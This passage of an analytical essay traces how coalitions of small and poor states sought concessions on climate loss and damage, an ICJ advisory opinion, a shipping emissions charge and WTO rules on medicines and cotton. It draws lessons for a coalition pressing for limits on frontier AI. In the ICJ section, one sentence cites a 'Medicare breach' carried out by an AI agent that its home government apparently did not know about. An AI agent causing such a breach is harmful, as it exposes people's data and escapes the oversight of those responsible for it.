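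AI has no measure that works as well as temperature. The computing power used to train a model is measurable, but the labs hold the records, and improved methods let later models do more with the same computing power. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what people fear, but there are many of them and they are not fully reliable. A count of serious incidents would depend on companies reporting them. A coalition could choose one of these measures and campaign for a limit, as the islands did before the science on 1.5°C was complete. It would have to expect the labs' home governments to dispute both the measure and the limit.

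The IPCC recognised small islands as highly vulnerable in its first assessment, published in 1990, the year the islands formed their alliance. The UN created its scientific panel on AI only in 2025, so an AI coalition can't yet appeal to decades of reports that the US and China have helped to approve.

A coalition of weak states could still copy the review that the islands won in Cancún. For example, it might ask for experts to compare drawing the line at models that help a skilled attacker shut down a power grid with drawing it only at models that could do so unaided. The United States and China could agree to such a study without restricting any company. If the experts then found the second, looser line inadequate, both governments would have to respond to a finding they had requested.

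The islands' timetable would be much harder to copy. They needed seven years to get from the Poznań talks to the Paris Agreement, and the IPCC's report came three years later. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so a five-year review would assess systems that nobody uses any more.

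## Climate talks: money for losses, a court opinion and a shipping charge

The 1.5°C goal did not specify what any particular government had to do or pay. Vulnerable states have sought firmer obligations through a fund for climate losses, an opinion from the UN's highest court, and a charge on emissions from ships.

### Money for losses

"Loss and damage" is the UN's term for harm that climate change causes despite efforts to cut emissions and adapt, such as land lost to the sea. In 1991, during the talks on the first climate treaty, Vanuatu proposed an insurance pool on behalf of the small islands. Industrialised countries would have had to fund the pool, which would have compensated low-lying countries for losses from rising seas. Half of each country's share of the cost would have depended on its national income and half on its carbon dioxide emissions, so a country with 30% of the group's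 income and 40% of the group's emissions would have paid 35%. The islands adapted the formula from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents, which used reactor capacity instead of emissions.

Industrialised countries did not accept the pool, and the 1992 convention mentions insurance only among the actions that governments should consider. The largest polluters understandably disliked the formula, which based contributions partly on emissions. If a fund for AI accidents used the same formula with computing power in place of emissions, the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, would owe 37.5% of the total, plus a share based on its income.

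In 2013, days after a typhoon devastated the Philippines, a conference in Poland gave developing countries a permanent body, the Warsaw International Mechanism. It was set up to gather knowledge and coordinate support, but it had no money to hand out.

In Paris in 2015, the islands wanted the new treaty to treat loss and damage separately from adaptation. The United States feared that this would expose it to claims for compensation. As a compromise, Article 8 of the Paris Agreement recognises the importance of addressing loss and damage, but the decision adopting the agreement states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Tuvalu, Nauru and several other islands declared when they joined that they were not giving up their rights under other international law, so the legal argument was left for later.

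They got a fund in 2022, at the climate conference in Egypt. UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage* records that governments created it for developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change. A year earlier, in Glasgow, developing countries had asked for something similar and got a series of discussions. Three things seem to have changed the donors' minds:

- **A larger coalition.** Pakistan chaired the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, only months after floods had covered much of its own territory. The group held together behind the demand for a fund, so donors were facing China and over 130 developing countries as well as the islands.
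- **A split among the donors.** In the last days, the European Union said that it would accept a fund if the money went to the most vulnerable countries, if more countries paid in, and if the conference did more to cut emissions. The United States was then isolated and dropped its opposition. The EU got the focus on vulnerable countries but little of what it wanted on emissions.
- **A low price.** Governments had put the subject on the agenda on the understanding that it would not involve liability or compensation, and the decision did not oblige any country to pay a particular amount.

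The low price probably explains much of the fund's later difficulty raising money. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that governments pledged about $661 million when they launched the fund in Dubai in 2023, but only about $144 million more over the next two years. All contributions are voluntary. The United States pledged $17.5 million and left the fund's board in March 2025. By October 2025, Italy had not begun the paperwork for its €100 million, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *What happened at the seventh meeting of the Board*.

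| The fund in 2026 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Requests from developing countries by July | 2,800 |
| Pledges by September | 822 |
| Money available in July | 474 |
| Provisionally set aside for Nepal in October | 20 |

The figure for available money comes from *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), which also reports that donors had not signed agreements for nearly $197 million of their pledges. After the board made its allocations in July, less than $100 million was left for new decisions.

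Nepal was the fund's first test in an emergency. Floods in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people there, and the government asked for $20 million, the most that the fund allows for one project. Estimated damage and losses were $2.7 billion, and the fund had not then paid out anything to any country (Carbon Brief, *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs*, 2026). The board set the money aside at an emergency meeting in October. *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026) called this the fund's first payout, but the money still needed final approval (CNA, *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid*, 2026). The board planned to consider its first regular package of requests in mid-December.

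Developing countries have some power inside the fund. A UNFCCC presentation lists a rule that at least half the start-up money must go to small islands and the least developed countries. But the World Bank is the fund's interim host and trustee, and The Conversation argues that this gives donors disproportionate influence. In July 2026, for example, the board wanted to help countries prepare their requests but could not agree on who should sign the funding agreements. If the Bank signed, the board would first have to show, through a process that satisfied the Bank, that each recipient's financial safeguards were equivalent to the Bank's. European members objected to letting the board's own chairs sign instead, and the scheme stalled.

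*Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) describes another argument at the same meeting. Developing countries wanted the board to use the word "urging" when asking for new contributions, and developed countries preferred "encouraging". Developing countries got their wording, but the donors rejected a 2026 event for new government pledges. Hong writes for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that sides with developing countries, and relies partly on unnamed participants. Still, the reported outcome matches the fund's finances.

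The argument continued at the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey. The least developed countries wanted the text to call on developed countries for substantial new grants. The final version dropped even a milder sentence about adequate and predictable resources, according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026).

### An opinion from the International Court of Justice

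The islands' reservations about Article 8 mattered once they turned to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states and advises UN bodies on legal questions. Tuvalu cannot simply sue the United States or China there, because the Court needs both sides' consent and neither country accepts its jurisdiction in general. However, the UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned if enough members vote for it, and small states have the votes.

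Palau tried to organise a request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice in 2011, but the United States opposed the idea and it never reached a vote. In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific took up the idea and lobbied Pacific governments. Vanuatu agreed to lead in 2021. It assembled a core group of 18 countries, including Germany, New Zealand, Bangladesh, Singapore and Uganda, to draft the question, so the request did not look like a complaint by island states against rich ones. The draft asked what states must do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are for states whose acts or omissions have caused significant harm. It named no country. More than 130 countries sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2023.

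Meanwhile, a group founded by two other island states, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu, sought an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal advised in May 2024 that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution.

The ICJ gave its opinion in July 2025, and the judges were unanimous. Its main conclusions were:

- States must use due diligence, meaning serious and appropriate efforts, to prevent significant harm to the climate. This is a duty under general international law, so a state can't escape it by leaving the Paris Agreement.
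- A national climate plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition. Governments do not have complete freedom to pledge whatever they like.
- A state can breach its duties by failing to regulate companies under its jurisdiction, and by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels.
- A state in breach must stop, and may owe compensation. The claimant has to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage.

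The Court also found that the climate treaties do not displace the general rules on state responsibility. The Paris clause on liability therefore protects the United States less than its negotiators probably hoped. Proving that one country's emissions caused a particular flood is still very difficult.

National courts can use the opinion even though it binds nobody. In January 2026 a court in The Hague drew on it, among other authorities, when it ruled that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Vanuatu also drafted a General Assembly resolution to follow up the opinion. In February the United States was urging other governments to get Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, which suggests that Washington thought the opinion could do it some harm. But the arguments in Turkey over the loss and damage fund show that the opinion had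 done little to make donors give more money.

A coalition could ask the General Assembly to request a similar opinion from the Court on what states must do to prevent AI systems developed under their jurisdiction from causing significant harm in other states. The Court's conclusion about private companies would be especially useful, because a state that hosts an AI lab could not defend itself by saying that the lab, not the government, had trained the model.

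Weak states could also build on older rulings. In 1949 the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The word "knowingly" would make this rule hard to apply to a case like the Medicare breach, since nothing suggests that the US government knew what OpenAI's agent was doing. After a series of such incidents, a government would find it harder to plead ignorance. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the Court found that states must assess the environmental impact of projects that could do significant harm across a border. Testing a model before release is a rough equivalent, although the judges would have to extend a rule about rivers and air to software.

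Weak states seeking an opinion on frontier AI from the International Court of Justice would have a weaker basis for their case than they had on climate. In the climate case, they could rely on widely ratified treaties and on scientific reports that governments had approved line by line. There is no comparable treaty on frontier AI, and experts still disagree about the gravest risks. The United States and Britain have also questioned whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. The Court might give a vague answer, or one that helps the states where AI labs are based by finding that no clear duty exists. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it could not decide whether using them would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. A coalition would therefore do better to ask about states' duties to assess risks, notify other countries of accidents and regulate companies than about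 whether building superintelligence is legal.

The Court took 28 months to answer the request. A similar delay would matter less for an opinion on AI than for a scientific review, because a general duty to test and notify would also apply to models released in the meantime. But the Court can't use an advisory opinion to send inspectors, set compensation or order a lab to delay a release. The United States and China could both ignore the opinion, and a state that wanted to enforce it would need a court with jurisdiction over them.

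### A charge on shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates ships, can adopt binding rules by majority vote. Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2021 the Marshall Islands and the Solomon Islands proposed a levy of $100 per tonne of emissions, and Pacific states later asked for $150. They wanted much of the money to go to vulnerable countries.

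In April 2025 the IMO approved a weaker plan, the net-zero framework. It would set two limits on the emissions intensity of a ship's fuel, one stricter than the other, and tighten both over time. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above both. A ship that emitted 10,000 tonnes, with 500 between the limits and 300 above both, would pay $164,000, compared with $1 million under a flat levy of $100 a tonne. Sixty-three countries voted for the framework, 16 voted against and 24 abstained. The abstainers included several Pacific states, which thought it too weak.

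The charge was still likely to raise around $10 billion a year, and the United States tried to stop it before the final vote in October. It threatened countries that supported the plan, saying it could charge them port fees, restrict visas for crews, ban their ships from American ports and sanction officials. It has made similar threats over rules for its technology companies. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

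The procedure helped the opponents. Adopting the framework required two thirds of the votes, but postponing it required only a simple majority. A government afraid of the United States could vote for delay without saying it opposed the charge.

The threats were also much more costly for a country to resist alone than for the group to resist together. Suppose the charge would bring a small state $20 million in benefits, and its vote has a one-in-twenty chance of deciding the result. Supporting the charge is then worth $1 million to it on average, so the threat of a port fee that would cost it $2 million is enough to change its vote. If many states make the same calculation, the majority disappears and each loses the $20 million.

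It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. China had supported the framework in April but voted to postpone it, and fear of visa restrictions was probably not the main reason. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the EU and abstained. Some developing countries also worried about the price of imports. But the margin was eight votes, so the United States needed to sway only a few governments.

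The majority's collapse was temporary. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite American pressure. The shipping industry also helped. Schuler (2026) described in *Shipping Industry Presses for Global IMO Climate Deal* an appeal by nine major shipping associations, which warned that uncertainty was discouraging investment in cleaner ships. But unlike Japan's exporters in the farm talks, the associations had no leverage over the government blocking the deal, and American oil and gas producers stood to lose from the charge.

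When governments met in London in the week of 30 November 2026, the EU, China, Brazil and the small islands backed the framework. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States rejected any global levy and offered a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas. The supporters did not force a vote, and the meeting ended with a second delay. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for blocking a design that most governments supported.

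The meeting also approved a compromise text as a basis for further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text replaces the two limits with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It would also let shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into a fund, and they would keep the returns. A delegate told Carbon Brief that the money would go to the most profitable projects and that small islands would be the last to benefit. Any charge will now start in 2029 at the earliest, with ships having to comply from 2030.

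Tonga objected that the text merely put off the main disputes. Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe said his country would consider "taking the fight elsewhere", including to the ICJ, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Going to the ICJ would probably mean another advisory opinion, with the same limits as the first.

### What each attempt cost the powerful states

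| Attempt | Cost to powerful states | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and damage fund | Whatever they choose to give | A fund exists, with far less money than countries have requested |
| ICJ opinion | Nothing at once, but a greater risk of lawsuits | The Court has stated the duties, and nobody can enforce them directly |
| Shipping charge | Around $10 billion a year from shipowners and their customers worldwide | Governments have postponed it twice and may weaken it |

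One month of the shipping charge would have raised about as much as all the pledges to the loss and damage fund since 2023. This suggests that powerful states resisted only where giving way would have been expensive.

Cost explains only part of these outcomes. The United States accepted the fund and let the request to the Court go through under Joe Biden, then threatened the shipping charge's supporters under Donald Trump. A different government might have opposed the charge without threatening anyone. Cost alone doesn't explain the EU's position either, since it supported the compulsory charge while insisting that payments for loss and damage stay voluntary. The EU had been charging ships for emissions on voyages to its ports since 2024, so a global charge would impose on foreign competitors a burden that European trade already faced. A coalition seeking an AI testing rule could look for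 a similar ally in a government that already imposes such a rule at home and wants its rivals' companies to face it too.

Even with such an ally, exposed members would face the threat of retaliation, so they would need a compensation fund that their partners had paid into before the vote. If half a dozen richer members shared the $2 million cost of a port fee, the small state in the example above could afford to keep its promise.

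## Trade talks: patents on medicines, cotton and blocked deals

The United States delayed the shipping charge by winning over a few members of a majority. A deal at the World Trade Organization (WTO) is easier to stop, because the WTO normally decides by consensus, so a single government can block it. Weak states have used this power for more than two decades. In 2001 it helped them win a real concession on medicines, but on other occasions they blocked a deal and got little in its place.

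### How the WTO decides

The WTO's rules allow its 166 members to vote, but they almost never do. They decide by consensus instead, so any member at the meeting can block a decision by objecting. A country with no delegate there can't object, and many countries struggle to send one. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd (2011) report in *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO* that most poor and weak members have only two or three professional staff in Geneva, where the WTO is based.

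Much of the bargaining at the WTO takes place in small "green room" meetings, where a few governments work out a compromise and then present it to everyone else (Patel, 2007, *New Faces in the Green Room*). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada traditionally dominated these meetings. A minister from Benin who disliked the result could still object, but would do so alone and at the last minute.

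Coalitions have made these talks less lopsided. Dozens of countries with a common position can send one delegate to speak for them all, and Patel found that the WTO's staff and members now deliberately include such delegates. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd also report the more sceptical view that coalitions have made the poorest members look less excluded without changing much.

In a large round of trade talks, members also treat nothing as agreed until everything is agreed. A country that cares only about cotton can therefore hold up a deal on banking or cars. This makes its veto more valuable, but the country can also lose a promise on cotton if the talks fail over something else.

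These rules give weak states more power to stop agreements than to write them. Draper and Sally (2005), in *Developing Country Coalitions in Multilateral Trade Negotiations*, called the power to stop agreements "negative" bargaining power and expected most poor countries to have little of the "positive" kind for the foreseeable future. The best counterexample is the outcome on medicines at the WTO's November 2001 conference in Doha, Qatar.

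### How the medicines coalition won

The WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires most members to grant 20-year patents on medicines. It also lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows another company to make a patented drug without the patent owner's permission if it pays the owner. Governments disagreed about when they could do this, and using the power risked legal action. In 1998, about 40 drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. The United States later brought a WTO complaint against Brazil's patent law.

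African countries, joined by Brazil, India and others, asked for a declaration that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" governments from protecting public health. *Reframing the issue* (Odell and Sell, 2006) examines how a coalition with no obvious power made significant gains against drug companies and the companies' home governments. As the title suggests, the coalition did this largely by changing how the issue was framed.

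Rich countries had presented patents as property and copying as theft in the talks that produced TRIPS, but the coalition presented patents as a matter of life and death. This argument was persuasive in 2001, when more than four million South Africans had HIV and a year's treatment cost $10,000 or more at Western prices. That February, the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply of the same drugs for $350.

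Charities and activists also made this argument to the public in rich countries, and pressure from voters there gave the coalition more bargaining power. The British-based charity Oxfam campaigned for cheaper medicines and published *Cut the Cost*, a report on how WTO patent rules affected poor people. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders and American AIDS activists made the same case to journalists in rich countries. The drug companies dropped their South African lawsuit in April 2001. Forman (2008) argues in *“Rights” and wrongs* that the lawsuit and the public anger about it transformed the world's approach to AIDS treatment in Africa.

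Then someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The German company Bayer held the patent on the best-known treatment, ciprofloxacin (Cipro). The US government suggested that it might override the patent, and within days Bayer offered a 50% discount, according to *The Promise of Doha*, by the South African legal group SECTION27. Developing countries cited the threat in their own case, as KFF Health News' *As WTO Meeting Approaches, Developing Countries Seeking Greater Access to Drugs* (2001) reported two weeks before the conference. If five deaths could justify overriding a patent, it was hard to explain why millions of deaths from AIDS could not. The scare helped the coalition, which had made its demand before the attacks, but it probably wouldn't have helped one that had no text ready.

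Rich countries were also divided. *Access to Medicines and the Doha WTO*, a briefing by campaigners at Doctors Without Borders, identified the United States and Switzerland as the clear dissenters, while the EU looked for a compromise. The United States tried to divide the coalition, but it held together. The United States had offered the poorest countries more time before they had to protect drug patents, and had offered sub-Saharan African countries a promise not to bring WTO cases over AIDS drugs. Neither offer covered Brazil or India, whose factories could supply the others with cheap medicines.

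Moral pressure alone might not have been enough, but developing countries could also withhold their agreement to a new round of trade talks. Rich countries badly wanted the Doha conference to launch one. The previous conference, in Seattle in 1999, had failed, and according to a history published by ERIA, an economic research institute in Jakarta, politicians and newspapers presented a new round as an answer to the attacks of 11 September. The American Prospect, a liberal American magazine, reported that the United States and Switzerland backed down only when the dispute over medicines seemed likely to wreck the conference.

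The coalition compromised as well. The final declaration states that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health, which is softer than "shall not prevent", and it repeats their commitment to the agreement. But it also confirms that each government may decide on what grounds to issue a compulsory licence and what counts as a national emergency. Shadlen (2004), in *Patents and pills, power and procedure*, points out that developing countries lacked the power to rewrite TRIPS, so they sought to clarify and affirm rights they already had. This made the demand much easier to grant, because the United States could accept it without changing its own patent law or admitting that TRIPS was a mistake.

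### Why the Like Minded Group got less

Another coalition at Doha, the Like Minded Group, did much worse, although several countries belonged to both. The group had 14 members by then, including India, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and Uganda. It wanted rich countries to correct what it saw as imbalances in the 1994 agreements, such as the slow opening of their textile markets. It also opposed negotiations that the EU favoured on four new subjects, known as the Singapore issues: investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures.

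*The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Narlikar and Odell, 2006) studies the Like Minded Group's record from 1998 to 2001. The group made many detailed proposals, but offered rich countries nothing until they had granted its demands. *Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003) explains why this approach often fails. If a coalition demands large concessions and won't make any in return, its opponents can usually give up less by making separate offers to its members. Once one member accepts, the others fear being left alone and leave too. A strong leader can make this worse. Smaller members of the Like Minded Group could expect India to go on fighting whatever they did, so they had less reason to turn down an offer.

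Several members had other interests to protect. In October 2001 the EU gave Pakistan better access for its textiles, mainly in return for help against the Taliban. For African members, the most important offer was about their existing trade with Europe.

That trade depended on the Cotonou Agreement of 2000, under which the EU charged low or no tariffs on most goods from African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) countries, many of them former European colonies. WTO rules normally require a member to treat all other members equally, so the agreement needed a waiver. Latin American banana exporters and Asian tuna exporters, which paid higher tariffs, were reluctant to grant one. As long as the waiver was in doubt, an ACP exporter could lose its advantage in Europe.

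WTO members granted the waiver on 14 November 2001, the day they launched the new round. The ACP countries accepted the round, though many had been sceptical about it. The waiver worked as a side payment to dozens of countries at once. The EU gave up little, because it wanted to keep the arrangement anyway, and much of the burden fell on rival exporters in countries such as Ecuador and Thailand. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Zimbabwe belonged to the Like Minded Group and benefited from the waiver, so it weakened the group even though its purpose was broader.

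It would be unfair to call this a simple betrayal, since the ACP countries had needed the waiver for their exports and Narlikar and Tussie count it as a success for them. But it lasted only until the end of 2007, and the EU then expected these countries to open their own markets in return for continued access. They had consented to a round of talks that would last much longer than the benefit they received in return. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (Rolland, 2007) discusses trade preferences and bilateral agreements more generally as ways to counter coalitions.

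India held out almost alone at the end. Narlikar and Odell judged that the group had suffered a major loss by the time of the Doha conference and made relatively small gains, especially on its main issue. The group's complaints about the 1994 agreements got a paragraph in the main declaration and a separate decision, much of which was promises to look into them.

However, the Like Minded Group helped delay the Singapore issues. India obtained a statement from the conference chair that negotiations on them would need an "explicit consensus" at the next conference. In 2003, African countries used this statement, which had looked minor in 2001, to stop the negotiations from starting. In 2004, members dropped all the issues except customs procedures. The delay may have been the group's most valuable gain.

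The two coalitions differed in more than their willingness to compromise. The medicines coalition had one popular demand, campaigners in rich countries and a lucky coincidence, while the Like Minded Group had a long list of technical complaints. Narlikar and Odell offered their explanation as a hypothesis to test in other cases. The next conference, in Cancún, Mexico, in September 2003, was one such test.

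### Cancún and the coalitions that didn't break

The new round was supposed to make farm trade fairer, but a month before Cancún the United States and the EU published a joint proposal that protected many of their own subsidies. Developing countries responded with several coalitions:

- **The G20**, which briefly had 22 members, wanted deep cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies and tariffs. Brazil, India and China led it. (It has nothing to do with the G20 of large economies.)
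- **The G33**, led by Indonesia and the Philippines, wanted to shield some crops from tariff cuts and to raise tariffs when imports surged.
- **The G90** combined the African, ACP and least developed countries' groups. It came together on the last day, mainly to oppose the Singapore issues.
- **The Cotton Four**, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, wanted an end to cotton subsidies, and compensation until then.

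Many diplomats expected the G20 to split, because Brazil wanted to export more food while India wanted to protect hundreds of millions of people who lived off small farms. The members worked out a compromise before the conference. Under their proposal, rich countries would open their markets substantially, while developing countries would have more room to protect their own. The members also borrowed some of the G33's ideas, so the two groups didn't work against each other.

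Narlikar and Tussie heard in Cancún that the G20's smaller members were under strong pressure. The United States reportedly offered import quotas to Central American countries and threatened to slow regional trade deals. The group held together because Brazil, India and China showed no sign of leaving, so a small country that stayed would at least not be isolated.

The conference ended before anyone could find out whether the G20's unity would win a concession. On the last day, the chair, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, turned to the four Singapore issues instead of farming. Botswana, speaking for African countries, refused to negotiate on any of them, and South Korea insisted on all four. Derbez then closed the meeting.

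The G20 may have failed partly because its opponents didn't believe its threat to hold out. Suppose a trade deal is worth 100 to a rich country, and accepting the coalition's demand would reduce that value by 30. The country gets 70 if it accepts. If it refuses, it gets 100 when the coalition gives in and nothing when the coalition holds out. If the coalition holds out with probability *q*, refusing is worth 100(1 − *q*) on average, so accepting is better only if *q* is above 0.3.

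| Cost of the demand to the rich country | Chance of holding out above which it should accept |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 80 | 80% |
| More than 100 | It should never accept |

After the Like Minded Group collapsed, the United States and the EU had reason to expect a low *q*. Narlikar and Tussie consider this a plausible explanation for the stalemate, and suggest that the G20's unity could help later coalitions by making such threats more believable. But unity doesn't help if the other side would rather have no deal than accept the demand, and American and European politicians may have been close to that position on farm subsidies.

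They recommend starting with high demands and offering concessions once the coalition has shown that it will hold together. Ismail, a former South African trade negotiator, draws on Narlikar's work to argue similarly that a coalition willing to negotiate is more likely to win concessions and less likely to lose members. Making concessions is difficult for a coalition with a long list of demands, because each demand matters to at least one member. Members already struggle to agree on an opening position, and agreeing on what to give up is harder.

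The pressure continued after Cancún, and within weeks Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru left the G20. All six were negotiating or seeking trade agreements with the United States, and the chair of the Senate committee responsible for such agreements had publicly warned that he would remember how countries behaved in Cancún. A government such as Costa Rica's had more to gain from a trade agreement than from sharing in a possible victory over farm subsidies.

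The coalition survived the departures because its largest members stayed, and some of those that left later returned. Draper and Sally, who were otherwise sceptical of such groups, credit the G20 with a crucial part in the framework that restarted the talks in July 2004. By 2005, the United States and the EU were moving towards the G20's position on farm tariffs. Weak states seem to have been safest in a coalition whose main members were too large to punish.

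### What happened to cotton

The Cotton Four had about as strong a case as any group of poor countries could. Millions of people in West and Central Africa depended on cotton, while the United States paid roughly $3 billion a year to about 25,000 growers, which encouraged them to produce more and lowered the world price. The four countries asked for a change to a specific policy, presented it as a way to reduce poverty, and had the support of Oxfam and other campaigners. Yet the draft text in Cancún set no date for ending the subsidies. It suggested helping cotton-growing countries diversify away from cotton, which their delegates found insulting.

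Afterwards they got a special WTO committee on cotton and a promise in 2004 to treat the subject "ambitiously, expeditiously, and specifically". In Hong Kong in 2005, members agreed to end export subsidies for cotton and to cut domestic subsidies for it faster and further than those for other crops. But the larger domestic cuts were part of the round, so they would take effect only if members agreed on everything else.

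The Doha trade talks broke down in 2008, and the round was effectively over by the 2015 conference in Nairobi. Wilkinson, a political scientist, interprets Nairobi as the end of a long political contest over how to govern trade, not just as a failure to agree. Cotton growers in Mali were left with a promise of larger subsidy cuts but no trade round to deliver them.

Brazil had the same complaint about American cotton subsidies, but it brought a legal case in 2002 and won. The United States repealed one subsidy in 2006 but kept others, so WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate. Brazil published a list of American goods it would tax and threatened to suspend American patents and copyrights. In 2010 the United States began paying $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute.

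Benin and Chad had supported the case as third parties, but they got none of this money. They could have brought their own case and might well have won it, but a favourable ruling is worth much less to a country that can't enforce it. Chad buys so little from the United States that taxing those goods would hardly have hurt American exporters.

By late 2026 the cotton producers were still waiting. According to a statement by African campaigners published by SEATINI-Uganda (2026), the United States blocked any outcome on agriculture at the WTO's March conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and cotton subsidies dropped out of the discussions. Trade β Blog's *Pessimism reigns as WTO members struggle to kick-start farm talks* (2026) reported no movement by September. India and its allies wanted to prioritize subjects that members had already promised to negotiate, including cotton, but the United States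 refused to discuss these separately from farm trade as a whole.

| What the Cotton Four asked for in 2003 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An end to export subsidies | Agreed in 2005 and confirmed in 2015 |
| An end to subsidies for growers at home | No agreement |
| Compensation until the subsidies end | None, though donors pay for development projects |

Talks have moved from subsidies to investment. WTO's *Cotton* (2026) describes meetings in October at which donors reported their aid to cotton projects and Togo joined the original four countries and Ivory Coast in the group. A partnership launched in 2024 aims to attract $12 billion over ten years so that African countries can make clothes instead of exporting raw cotton. WTO's *Cotton partners launch drive to bring textile/garment investment to West, Central Africa* (2026) reports the start of a campaign to find investors. Raw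 cotton sells for about $1.80 per kilogram and is worth more than ten times that once it is made into clothing, so the investment could help a great deal if it arrives. But it doesn't address the subsidies that the countries complained about, and it costs American growers nothing.

Blocking the Cancún deal therefore got the Cotton Four attention, a committee and some aid, and spared them a bad agreement. But it couldn't make the United States cut its subsidies, because without an agreement the United States could keep paying them.

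### How countries have used the medicines declaration

The Doha Declaration had more practical effect. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and others issued compulsory licences for AIDS drugs between 2003 and 2007. Ellen 't Hoen, who had led the Doctors Without Borders campaign on medicines, and her colleagues later counted 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used or considered using the flexibility in TRIPS. About 100 of these involved compulsory licences or similar government measures. Some of the cases would have happened without the declaration, but officials could now cite a text that the United States had accepted. The threat of a licence also helped governments negotiate lower prices.

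A legal right didn't protect these governments from all pressure. After Thailand licensed an AIDS drug made by the American company Abbott in 2007, Abbott withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines there, and the US government moved Thailand to a list of countries with serious patent problems. The United States also negotiated stricter rules in bilateral agreements. Its agreement with Central America, for example, keeps generic companies from relying on the original maker's test data for at least five years, which can delay a cheap copy even when there is no patent. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala, which had all left the G20, are parties to that agreement.

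The declaration also left one problem open and told WTO members to solve it quickly. Medicines made under a compulsory licence had to be mainly for the domestic market, so a country without a drug industry could not easily import them. Members agreed on a solution on 30 August 2003, after negotiations that Matthews examines in *WTO Decision on Implementation of Paragraph 6 of the Doha Declaration*. The importing country normally has to tell the WTO which drug it needs and how much. The exporting country then issues a licence for exactly that amount, and the manufacturer has to give the drug special packaging or another distinctive feature so that nobody diverts it to richer markets.

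In its first two decades, this system supplied medicines to only one country, Rwanda, which notified the WTO in 2007 that it wanted to import an AIDS drug. The Canadian company Apotex delivered the drug in 2008 and 2009, but found the process so burdensome that it didn't want to repeat it. Bolivia tried to use the system in 2021 to buy Covid-19 vaccines from another Canadian company, but Canada never issued the licence. Few countries used the system partly because many could buy cheap Indian medicines without it, but the conditions rich countries had insisted on to prevent abuse also made legitimate use very unattractive.

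### The Covid-19 waiver

During the Covid-19 pandemic, India and South Africa tried to repeat the success of 2001. In October 2020, before any country had approved a Western vaccine, they asked the WTO to suspend rules on patents, copyright, designs and trade secrets for vaccines, treatments, tests and other products needed to fight the disease. More than 60 countries eventually sponsored the request, and over 100 supported it.

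They again presented the dispute as a matter of health, and campaigners again helped. The split among rich states was even wider than in 2001. In May 2021 the United States announced it would support a waiver for vaccines, while the EU, Britain and Switzerland remained opposed. But the coalition had much less to withhold. Rich countries weren't trying to launch a round of trade talks, and they had already ordered enough vaccine for their own people, so a delay mostly hurt countries still waiting for doses.

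WTO members reached a decision in June 2022, more than 20 months after the request:

| | Request of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, treatments, tests and other medical products | Vaccines only |
| Rights covered | Patents, copyright, designs and trade secrets | Mainly patents |
| Main effect | Governments could suspend protection | Developing countries could license and export vaccines more easily |
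| Duration | Until most of the world was immune | Five years |

The decision removed the rule that a licence must mainly serve the domestic market, which had been an obstacle. But it didn't cover trade secrets, and a company that wanted to copy an mRNA vaccine needed to know how to make it as well as have permission. By then there was also a surplus of vaccines. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, had stopped making its Covid-19 vaccine months earlier because it had hundreds of millions of unsold doses. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend the decision to treatments and tests, but by early 2024 they had given up. No government had notified the WTO that it was using the decision.

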